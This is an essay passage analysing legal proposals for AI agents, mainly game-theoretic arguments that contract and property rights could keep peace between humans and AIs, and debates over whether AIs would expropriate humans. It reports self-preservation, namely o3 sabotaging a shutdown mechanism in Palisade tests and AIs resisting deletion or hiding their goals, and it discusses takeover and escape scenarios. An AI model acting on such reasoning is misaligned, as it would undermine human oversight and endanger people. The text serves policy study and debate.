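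A merger between agents can hurt a lender who took no part in it. Suppose one agent has 1,000 dollars and owes 600, while another has 100 dollars and owes 900. The first agent's lender can expect full payment. After the agents merge, they have 1,100 dollars and owe 1,500. If they pay both lenders in proportion, the first agent's lender gets only 440 dollars, while the other gets 660 instead of 100. Separate registered companies would prevent this, because each lender could still claim its own borrower's assets.

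Promises about information are harder to keep apart. Before a merger, one agent may have promised to keep a client's plans secret, while the other promised to tell a rival client everything useful it knew. The merged agent knows the plans and cannot keep both promises. Registering the two agents separately would let the clients identify whom to sue, but the merged agent would still know the plans.

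Editing an agent matters little to a lender who only wants the money back, but more to a client who hired the agent for its honesty or skill. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a mind's earlier saved states could approve or veto changes after seeing their effects. A client's contract could require this, with a saved version of the agent checking whether the edited one still intended to do the work. Someone other than the operator would have to keep the saved version, or the operator could edit that too.

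Arbel and colleagues compare an agent that gradually gets new weights, instructions and memories to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. A company can likewise replace all its staff and still owe what it borrowed. If the debtor is a registered company, a court does not have to decide when the old agent ceased to exist.

### Whom to punish

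Punishing copies is harder than collecting a debt from them, because the right rule depends on what they want. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing the wrong one does nothing to deter the other. But if both are happy as long as either succeeds, the innocent twin might confess to protect her sister, or give her sister everything she owns so that no court could seize it. To deter these twins, the law would have to punish both. A Brazilian court did something similar when a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins had fathered a child and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

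There is only weak evidence on whether AI models act to protect their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, but the models may just have been reacting to a more dramatic warning.

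Bostrom and Shulman consider groups of minds whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Threatening to delete one member would not deter such a group, so the law might have to act against the goal or whoever created the minds. If a thousand copies were raising money for a project, for example, a court could fine the project.

### The agent, its company or the human behind it

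O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that current law puts duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would leave agents without personhood and attribute their actions to identifiable humans. This approach is simpler than creating a new kind of company, and it works well when a human gave the order or could have prevented the harm.

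Arbel and colleagues agree that the law should be able to trace each AI's actions to a human, but they think this is not enough. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable after one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart cannot watch every employee all the time, but the employee can prevent the murders by not committing them. The comparison is persuasive only if the AI agent has something to lose, as an employee who can go to prison does. An agent with no assets and no concern for its own future has no reason to fear a lawsuit.

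The A-corp is meant to give agents something to lose. It would own the computing power that an AI needs to pursue any goal. If the A-corp had to pay damages, its managers would have less to spend on their goals. They would also have reason to give keys only to AIs that shared those goals, because any other AI might waste the company's money or break the law in its name. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to run out of money, leaving companies that each pursue a consistent set of goals and respond to fines.

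This is a long-run prediction, and Hanson's point about cheating counts against it. If courts seldom caught offenders, the A-corps that survived might be those best at hiding the harm they did. Managers would also have to judge whether other AIs shared their goals. They might find it safest to trust only their own copies, in which case clans of copies would control many A-corps.

An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so someone could put very little money into a company that did dangerous work, or divide the work among many companies. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each company would cost something, and that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or exists to hide a fraud.

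The economist Shruti Rajagopalan has a more basic objection, quoted from a paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years the law has treated some non-humans as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without any such person, so Rajagopalan thinks the important question is how to enforce the law. She thinks personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A court could at least find an A-corp's human owner, but the owner might know nothing about what the AIs had done.

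Some governments may legislate before this debate ends. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

Even if A-corps worked as intended, they would not make AI agents full owners. The shipping company's agent could earn its 500 hours through an A-corp, and the A-corp could sue when head office took 400 back. But the A-corp would belong to a human, who might be entitled to close it down and keep whatever was left. An agent that wanted only to finish its task might not mind, but an upload would have more reason to object, because it would remember owning things in its own name.

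## The model in which contract rights for AIs make peace with humans pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue in their own names, without a company between them and their property. Both also worked on the A-corp proposal. Their reason is human safety, so the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything. They use game theory to argue that these rights would give humans and AIs a selfish reason not to fight each other.

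### The game without rights

An AI is now the property of the company that made it. Suppose its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, while a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company gains by deleting the old AI, and the law allows it to do so. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, whatever its goal, because it cannot pursue any goal once deleted. Governments and the public would probably help the company, so the AI also has a reason to disable them.

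In the model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
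| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against a peaceful opponent, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an attacker it brings 1,000 instead of nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. They assume that whoever strikes first has an advantage and that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. They acknowledge that the situation could instead resemble a game of chicken, in which giving way to an attacker is better than fighting back, as it was for the hawks and doves. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. That choice makes for a demanding test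 of their remedy, but it also means they have assumed rather than shown that present law would probably lead to war.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be shut down may not be enough

The law could forbid companies to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but a company could still make the AI work on the company's projects all day. In the model, an AI that puts up with this gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Oddly, this peace depends on humans making the AI work, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

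The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only that much to share with an obedient AI. They would have to give it more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting and would want to keep more than 3,000 themselves, so they would need more than 4,000.

An AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Every protection of this kind requires humans to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw it when the sacrifice became large. If humans expected AIs to grow stronger, they might attack while they could still win.

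### How contracts change the game

An ordinary sale that nobody enforces has the same structure as the war game. The buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller does best by taking the money without delivering. A court changes the payoffs by making whoever cheats pay damages, although the lawsuit costs both parties something.

| | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
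| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One keeps it and the other cheats | 0 for the honest party, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

With a court, keeping the bargain is better for each party whatever the other does.

A court could not enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs. If the AIs broke it and won, humans would have no court to go to, and if humans broke it and destroyed the AIs, nobody would be left to sue. The shipping company's promise of 500 hours is small enough for a court to enforce, because the agent, the company and the court can all survive a breach.

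Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on a long series of small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, and then make another such deal, and another. Each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. An attack would end the series, so the large game now looks like this:

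| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

A contract leaves both sides better off, unlike a right not to be shut down, so humans have a reason to keep honouring it. But contracts need other rights to support them. If AIs could not own property, the shipping company could hand over the hours and then take them back. If AIs could not sue for deliberate harm, the company could threaten to destroy the agent unless it accepted worse terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade even with other Portuguese merchants, because they could not recover a debt once the debtor was in prison.

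Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace among humans. In India, cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But the countries that fought the First World War had traded heavily with one another. Salib and Goldstein also mention that war as one that may have begun because one side feared a rising rival.

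### How much trade is enough

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones. They say including it would generally just require more deals, but no number of deals would be enough if the parties discounted the future too heavily.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each round of trade adds 100 and that each side values the next round at 95 per cent of this one. An endless series of rounds is then worth 100 + 95 + 90.25 and so on, or 2,000 in total. If each side also has the 3,000 from mutual peace, the total is 5,000, the same as a sure gain of 5,000 from attacking. If each side values the next round at less than 95 per cent, attacking is worth more. For the gains from trade alone to reach 5,000, each side would have to value the next round at no less than 98 per cent of this one, or about 99.94 per cent with Salib and Goldstein's own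 gain of 3 per deal.

This is less demanding than it sounds if deals are frequent. At one deal a day, valuing tomorrow's deal at 99.94 per cent of today's means valuing a deal a year away at about 80 per cent, and a large economy would make far more than one deal a day. But the percentage has to reflect both impatience and the risk that trade will stop. An AI that expected its operator to replace it next month would have little reason to value next year's deals.

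A more serious problem is that the model sets an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. The appendix has a smaller example with three rounds, in which each deal adds 4 to each side's total and a lone attacker ends up with 10. After two rounds of trading, each side has earned 8. Trading once more brings this to 12, while attacking leaves the attacker with 10, so both sides trade.

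A real attacker would probably keep most of what it had earned. If it kept all 8, attacking in the third and last round would bring its total to 18, so both sides would attack then. Expecting this, they would attack in the second round, and for the same reason in the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that peace requires a series with no fixed end. Even then, a side that keeps its earnings should consider only future trade. An AI that had already made 1,667 profitable deals would have no more reason to keep the peace than one that had made none, if both expected the same future trade.

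The winner of a war would keep producing afterwards. Humans who took total control of an AI could make it go on working for them, and a victorious AI could run the factories it had captured. Suppose the winner could make 4 a round by itself with both sides' resources, compared with 3 a round from trade. Peace would then never be the better choice, however many rounds followed. The model works only if each side gains more from trading with the other than from seizing its property.

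### Peace is only one of two equilibria

War remains possible even if trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the new game to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other will help does better to catch a hare alone.

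A trade value of 5,000 only makes peace possible. The more trade is worth beyond that, the less each side has to trust the other. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose peace only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other will not attack. If a side thinks the other is as likely to attack as not, it should choose peace only if trade is worth more than 6,000. If trade is worth 10,000, a side need only be more than about 17 per cent sure that the other will not attack.

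Salib and Goldstein argue that peace is "risk-dominant", which roughly means it is the better choice for a side that has no idea what the other will do. This is true if trade is valuable enough. In the appendix's three-round example, though, a side that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade expects a payoff of 6 whether it attacks or trades.

Law could help the two sides choose peace by making it a focal point. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are strong enough to attack. Humans could make weak AIs work for nothing, so giving up that free labour by granting them contract rights would show that humans meant to cooperate. Humans might worry that they could not take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs did something frightening, people would probably unite against them, and the rights would not prevent this. That may reassure humans,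 but it gives AIs a reason to doubt that the rights would protect them when they most needed protection.

### Two players or millions

Salib and Goldstein model humanity as one player and AIs as another. They think this might be quite accurate for AIs, since millions of copies that share a goal and can coordinate would act like a single decision-maker.

The model is less accurate for humans. The paper itself says that a company that deletes an AI keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. A company could therefore start a war even if peace were better for humanity as a whole. Giving AIs contract and property rights would help, because a court could then stop the company.

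The gains from trade would be unevenly spread, so people who had nothing to sell to AIs might vote to confiscate AIs' savings, even if people who traded with AIs objected. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because this would destroy the benefits of trading with them. The comparison is fair as long as voters can see that they would lose something by confiscating AIs' savings. But unlike foreign companies, AIs would have no government of their own to complain to.

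If there were many AIs with different goals, no single AI could expect to gain 5,000 by attacking, because it would face the police and perhaps other AIs. The original dilemma might then never arise. But one reckless AI could frighten humans into withdrawing the rights of all the others.

### AIs that are neither weak nor overwhelming

The argument applies only to AIs of moderate power. Humans can switch off a weak AI, such as Salib and Goldstein's example, GPT-4. An overwhelmingly powerful AI could defeat humans with almost no losses and would need nothing from them, so it would ignore the rights. Salib and Goldstein think the range in between is very wide, and they argue that for AIs within it, rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise have started immediately.

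Delay could weaken humans' position, however, because an AI could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over. If the AI's chance of winning then rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from a war and humans could expect 8. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but humans would get at most 28 per cent.

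For this reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose three rights that people have in some form:

- A right to self-improvement would let AIs change the balance of power quickly. Humans who saw this coming might stop honouring the AIs' other rights.
- A right to reproduce would let AIs outnumber humans many times over, because copying software is so much easier than raising a child.
- A right to privacy would let AIs develop new abilities in secret. It would also make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength, and wars often begin when the sides disagree about who would win.

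They would also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, and require them to keep records of how they used computing power. Owning property would make AIs, like A-corps, vulnerable to fines. The size of a fine would depend on how far the violation helped an AI to escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. But an AI with money could pay a human research company to improve it indirectly, and regulators would have to recognise that the company's work was doing this.

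Humans could also try to keep war dangerous for AIs. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky. So would a system for destroying the most advanced chip factories in an emergency, because losing them might hurt AIs much more than people.

### What humans would have to sell

The trade would continue only if humans remained useful to AIs. AIs might buy land or machines from humans, but once the AIs had all they wanted, humans could offer only their work. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually become more efficient than humans at every task, but think AIs might hire humans even then.

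Their argument relies on comparative advantage. Alice, a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge 300 dollars. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

An AI can copy itself, so it would not be short of time as Alice is, but it might be short of chips or electricity. Whether it gains from hiring humans depends on which is scarcer. Suppose, with invented figures, that repairing a server takes an AI five hours of chip time and ten units of electricity. A human could do the repair without the AI's chips, but needs thirty units of energy for food, housing and travel. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI gains by hiring the human. If energy is scarcer, the AI gains nothing from the trade, because the human needs three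 times as much energy to do the job. The AI would be better off having the energy that humans use. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

One hope is that powerful AIs would solve an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips. But AIs that could build reactors could probably build chip factories too. An AI would not pay a human more than it would cost to make and run the extra chips needed for the same job. As chips became cheaper, the most it would pay would fall, possibly below what a human needs to live on.

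Comparative advantage explains why Alice would rather hire Betty than do the work herself, but it does not show that Alice would gain more from hiring Betty than from taking Betty's house if nobody could stop her. Likewise, a human's land and electricity might be worth far more to an AI than the human's work, even if the work was worth something.

### Barnett's case for freedom

Matthew Barnett also argues for giving AIs legal rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects that the first AIs with long-term goals of their own will be too weak to take over the world, but will try to escape from their operators or persuade people to free them. If humans respond only with tighter control, AIs will have good reason to hide their goals, since revealing them could lead to deletion. An AI that could own property and trade could pursue its goals openly.

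Barnett's example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human, it would risk being shut down for stealing metal, so it would do better to earn money and buy the metal. Barnett thinks humans would lose little by granting rights to AIs that turned out to share human goals, because such AIs could give their income away. He would also keep some controls on AIs.

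One commenter compared this to stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for a way. An AI that is allowed to own property but not to start a pandemic could make more paperclips by doing both. The pandemic would not make it ill, and it might accept a 40 per cent chance of getting caught if success doubled its wealth.

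Barnett replied that people with very different values usually live together peacefully, and that well-chosen laws would leave most AIs with no strong reason to harm humans. The commenter answered that almost all humans want to fit in with the people around them, and that this holds society together more than Barnett thinks. Among AIs without that motive, the commenter argued, even the police officers and judges would look for chances to cheat. Barnett thinks such motives come mostly from culture, and that AIs would adopt similar ones because they work.

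Some invented figures show how both could be partly right. Suppose an AI with property rights can earn 200 honestly. A crime would bring it another 100, but with a 40 per cent chance that it gets caught and loses everything. Committing the crime would leave it with 180 on average, so it stays honest. Without property rights, it would earn nothing honestly and 60 on average from the same crime, so it would commit the crime. But if the crime were worth 200, even the AI with property rights would commit it, because it would end up with 240 on average. Property rights can therefore prevent many small crimes but may not prevent the large ones that people fear most.

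Another commenter thought companies and states offered some hope, because institutions restrain them even though they pursue their own interests quite ruthlessly. The first commenter replied that companies also lobby for weaker rules and hide the harm they do. The people who run them need clean air and a habitable planet, while AIs might not.

Barnett expects AIs to have little reason to attack humans in the long run, because humans will be too unimportant to get in their way. He compares humans in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who rarely interfere with anyone else's plans. This is a weak defence of property in particular, because people have often taken hunter-gatherers' land without regarding its owners as a threat.

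### Sekatskaya's social contract

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya goes further than Barnett in rejecting control. Threatening to delete an AI unless it accepts human values can work only if the AI wants to survive and humans always keep power over it. Sekatskaya thinks humans cannot keep power over AIs that are faster and more intelligent than they are, and that the threat teaches AIs to hide their aims in the meantime. A permanent worldwide halt to development would be safer, but she thinks governments and companies would almost certainly never agree to one.

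She therefore proposes a social contract between humans and AIs. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and AIs would own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. In return, they would pay taxes and be liable for the harm they did. Humans would extend these rights gradually as each side showed it could be trusted. AIs would have reason to keep the contract because a war could damage the power stations and chip supplies they depend on.

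Sekatskaya's list of rights overlaps with Salib and Goldstein's, which would let AIs sue anyone who deliberately harmed them. But she would also let AIs modify themselves and protect them from interference they hadn't consented to. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to self-improvement and monitor them closely. Their limits fit the game theory better, because an AI that can strengthen itself in private can change the payoffs that made peace worthwhile. Sekatskaya would reply that such limits add to the coercion that makes AIs deceptive.

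She also wants an AI's ownership of its computing power to be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. This would protect AIs from a company that wanted its machines back. It would also stop courts from seizing the computing power to pay the AI's debts, which would weaken one of the main ways to hold the AI to its promises.

Sekatskaya would judge AIs by whether they obey the law, without inspecting their inner workings, much as courts treat people. But she also argues against control because an AI that is only waiting for its chance can behave exactly like one that has accepted the rules, and that is just as true under a social contract. She would rely partly on other AIs to stop one that broke the contract, since an AI that seized power would threaten them all. The commenter who criticised Barnett described a harder case, in which AIs agree to take what humans own and share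 it among themselves.

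## Whether AIs would respect human property once they no longer needed humans

The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while AIs gain from trading with humans. Robin Hanson considered what might happen after that in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, most said short, stupid and easy to kill. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main point.

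Hanson compared the choice to moving abroad. Someone forced to leave their country would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and not fear theft. They would not look for a place where the people were sickly, or choose by a survey of people's values. A retiree has few skills to sell, so they care more about prices and safety. Humans would be in the retiree's position once robots became vastly more capable than people. If the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expected human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

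Hanson admitted that values matter when neighbours want the same scarce things, such as room on a hiking trail, but thought this would usually be a minor problem. It could be a major problem with digital minds, which would want land and electricity that humans also need. A reader objected that people who can build robots to obey the law can presumably give them other good values too. The objection is reasonable because developers train their AIs, whereas a retiree has to accept a country's inhabitants as they are.

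The comparison doesn't explain why the inhabitants would keep respecting a retiree's savings. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed enforcing retirement and inheritance contracts so consistently that later generations would be reluctant to break them, for fear of weakening everything else that depends on contracts.

### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes a fuller argument of this kind in *The case for AI property rights* (2025). He would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. He thinks humans could live entirely on rents and dividends, and unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AIs would want to hire them.

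Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win a civil war if Alaska resisted. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because every other owner would fear being next. People would then stop working and investing, so there would be less to buy even for those who kept their property.

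Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans and do useful work. He said AIs could take only from owners who produced nothing. Assadi replied that AIs would become obsolete too. The weakest AIs might still have jobs when humans had none, but newer models would eventually replace them, leaving them to live on their savings. They would therefore have reason to oppose a rule that allowed property to be taken from owners who were no longer useful.

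The strongest AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that they did 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything, and the strongest AIs could then lose more than they gained. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured machines. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs under threat could destroy their own machines and leave nothing to steal.

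An example with invented figures shows how much risk it would take to deter AIs from seizing human property. Suppose humans own 5 per cent of everything, and AIs consider taking that share and dividing it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. An AI with 19 dollars would end up with 20. If the seizure added more than 5 percentage points to its risk of later losing everything, it would do better on average to leave humans alone. But if humans owned 80 per cent, the same AI would end up with 95 dollars, and would gain on average as long as the added risk was below 80 points.

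Fear would therefore protect humans better once AIs owned most property, which Assadi expects to happen as AIs earn higher wages and invest them. The figures leave out losses from fighting and damage to the economy, both of which would make AIs more cautious. They also assume that taking from humans would make AIs feel less safe, which it might not.

### Eggs from a hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of AI. A page in its online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, argues that AIs would have little to fear from taking human property. If a farmer takes eggs from a hen in his barn, nobody concludes that he would rob his neighbours. Other AIs might likewise not see an AI that took from humans as a thief.

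Assadi considered three rules that AIs might adopt in place of present property law: only AIs can own things, only AIs that are superb at coordinating can own things, or a single AI owns everything.

Assadi has two answers to comparisons with animals. The first, from the writer Katja Grace, is that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if people could make them an offer, and humans, unlike ants, can understand offers from AIs. The second is that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, although he may understand very little of Amazon's contracts and software. Assadi thinks a weaker party keeps whatever rights it can understand, provided that both sides started out under the same system of property.

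Grace's point explains why people don't hire ants, but not why they would leave an ant's belongings alone if they had no job for it. The ice-cream seller is a better example, since Amazon probably doesn't need him either. But the law treats both him and Amazon as owners, and the police would protect him. His safety shows that people can respect a much less sophisticated owner, though they may respect some owners and not others, as with the farmer's eggs.

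Much would then depend on which boundary seemed obvious to AIs. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would draw attention to the boundary between humans and AIs, and that AI rebels might then attack all humans. After a successful slave revolt in Haiti, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there in 1804.

Filan raised the harder case of pigs. A pig can presumably understand not wanting to die, yet people kill pigs without worrying that AIs might one day follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat humans. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about that question a lot.

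Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. We could safely predict that the humans in the city would take over, but not when or how.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel prefers to compare humans with pensioners. In *give ais a stake in the future*, he estimates that an American with a six-figure income pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people. Few people would voluntarily give that much to strangers, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. Patel thinks AIs might support humans for the same reason, if the taxes and rules were not too burdensome.

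Pensioners, unlike mice, can make agreements and understand the laws that protect them. But they can also vote, and the people who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. AIs might worry about becoming obsolete as people worry about growing old, but that would not give humans political power. A reader of Patel's post doubted that any group had kept such power for long after losing its economic power. The mouse city is therefore a good argument against expecting humans to keep governing AIs or owning most of the world. It is less convincing against Hanson's hope that humans could keep a small share, because AIs would gain less by taking it.

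### Reading each other's minds

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check whether they were honest, so they might not have to judge one another by behaviour. AIs that were hard to read could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or two AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not take part, because they would not know how to design a trustworthy mind or recognise a proposal meant to cheat them.

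If AIs could read each other's minds, they would have less reason to fear that a thief who robbed a human would rob them next. Suppose one AI seizes a human's land. A second AI would normally take this as a sign that its own property was in danger. But if the second AI could see in the first one's mind that it would never rob an AI, the theft would give the second no new reason to worry.

Assadi doubts that AIs could do this reliably, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also thinks one party could hide a back door in a jointly built "treaty bot", the kind of enforcer Bostrom and Shulman propose. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree if each has reasons to hide its strength or cannot bind its future self.

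The opacity of today's AIs is weak evidence about AIs that could redesign themselves, but inspecting such AIs would be difficult for other reasons. The inspector would have to know that the mind it examined was the one controlling the other AI's machines, and that nobody would edit that mind afterwards. An AI might also refuse inspection to protect its business secrets, although an inspector that reports only its verdict, like Bostrom and Shulman's, could help.

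Assadi's point about obsolescence suggests a better reply. Even an AI that could inspect every existing mind would have to fear models not yet built. To feel safe after robbing humans, today's AIs would need a way to control what later AIs were like. If they built one powerful AI to do this, they would have to trust it with everything they owned.

### What happened to earlier owners

Assadi supports his argument with four historical cases, and historians' accounts of them are less encouraging than his.

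After taking power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized grain from peasants under a policy called War Communism. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40. This is close to the figures in Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR*, which compares 1921 with 1913. But Russia also went through a world war and a civil war in those years. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison, 2011) found that the economy did somewhat better during the world war than historians had thought, and correspondingly worse during the civil war. This fits Assadi's explanation, but it doesn't separate the effects of confiscation from those of the fighting.

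Peasants responded to the seizures by sowing less. In 1921 Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and let the peasants sell the rest of their crops. Harvests came close to their pre-war level by the mid-1920s, even though he didn't give back the landlords' estates, which peasants had divided among themselves. Idle humans would be more like the landlords than the peasants, so AIs might be able to take their property without lasting harm to production.

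From 1929 Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms and took most of their land and animals. This supports Assadi's view that one expropriation can lead to another, but the danger had not stopped the peasants from taking the estates.

The Russian peasants kept more than the landlords because the state needed their next harvest. Thompson (2025) argues similarly in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a superintelligence too strong for humans to punish might leave them some of what they make. If people could flee to a rival AI, an AI that took too much would drive them away. If they had nowhere to go, a patient AI would still limit what it took to protect its future income, and people could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on. In Thompson's model, an AI has no such reason to spare humans who produce nothing it wants.

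Assadi points out that some princely families in British India kept their lands until 1948. But the British annexed several states between 1848 and 1856, in some cases because a ruler had died without a natural heir. Some dispossessed rulers and landholders joined the great rebellion of 1857. The following year the Crown promised to respect the princes' rights. Thomas Metcalf's *The Aftermath of Revolt* (1964) describes how the British then came to rely on princes and landlords as allies. The princes governed about two fifths of the subcontinent, which saved the British the trouble and expense of governing it themselves.

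After independence, India's princes gave up their states in return for yearly payments that the constitution guaranteed, so they received an income without governing anything. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments. This is a small version of what Assadi thinks the other 49 states would never do to Alaska, and India suffered no collapse like Russia's. But many princes kept palaces and other private property, so this was far from total expropriation.

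The Cherokees are a more serious problem for Assadi's argument, because they had joined the economy of their stronger neighbours. By the late 1820s they had commercial farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. Georgia claimed their land anyway, distributed it by lottery and defied a Supreme Court ruling in their favour. In 1838 the army forced most of those who remained to move west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of roughly 16,000 died.

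Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson for abandoning Thomas Jefferson's policy of teaching Indians modern farming so that they would need less land. He thinks removal was irrational because it gave other tribes reason to distrust American promises. Removal also led to a war with the Seminoles, who resisted leaving Florida, and about 1,500 American soldiers died in it. But the two presidents' policies were not so different. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would acquire the Indian land within the state. The next year he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay them.

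Joining the same economy may even have made the Cherokees more of a target. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native*, Patrick Wolfe (2006) argues that their farms and constitution provoked Georgia's politicians by showing the Cherokees meant to stay. Other property owners do not seem to have feared being next. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) traces how investors in New York and Boston financed speculation in land that southern Indian nations were losing.

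Stuart Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) describes how American lawyers went from regarding Indians as owners of their land to regarding them as having only a right to occupy it. This change made it easier for investors to support the Indians' removal without thinking that it weakened their own titles.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. He attributes it partly to a huge gap in technology, and says the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds disputes the idea that they simply surrendered. He cites an 1846 petition in which survivors told Queen Victoria that they had not been prisoners, but had given up their country to the colony's governor after defending it. Aboriginal Tasmanians had killed about 200 colonists in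 the war. So negotiation was possible, but it did not save their land, which the colonists wanted for sheep. The British moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Their descendants live in Tasmania today.

| Owners | What the stronger side wanted | Whether it needed the owners | What the owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian landlords | Land | No | Very little |
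| Russian peasants until 1929 | Grain | Yes, to grow it | The use of their land |
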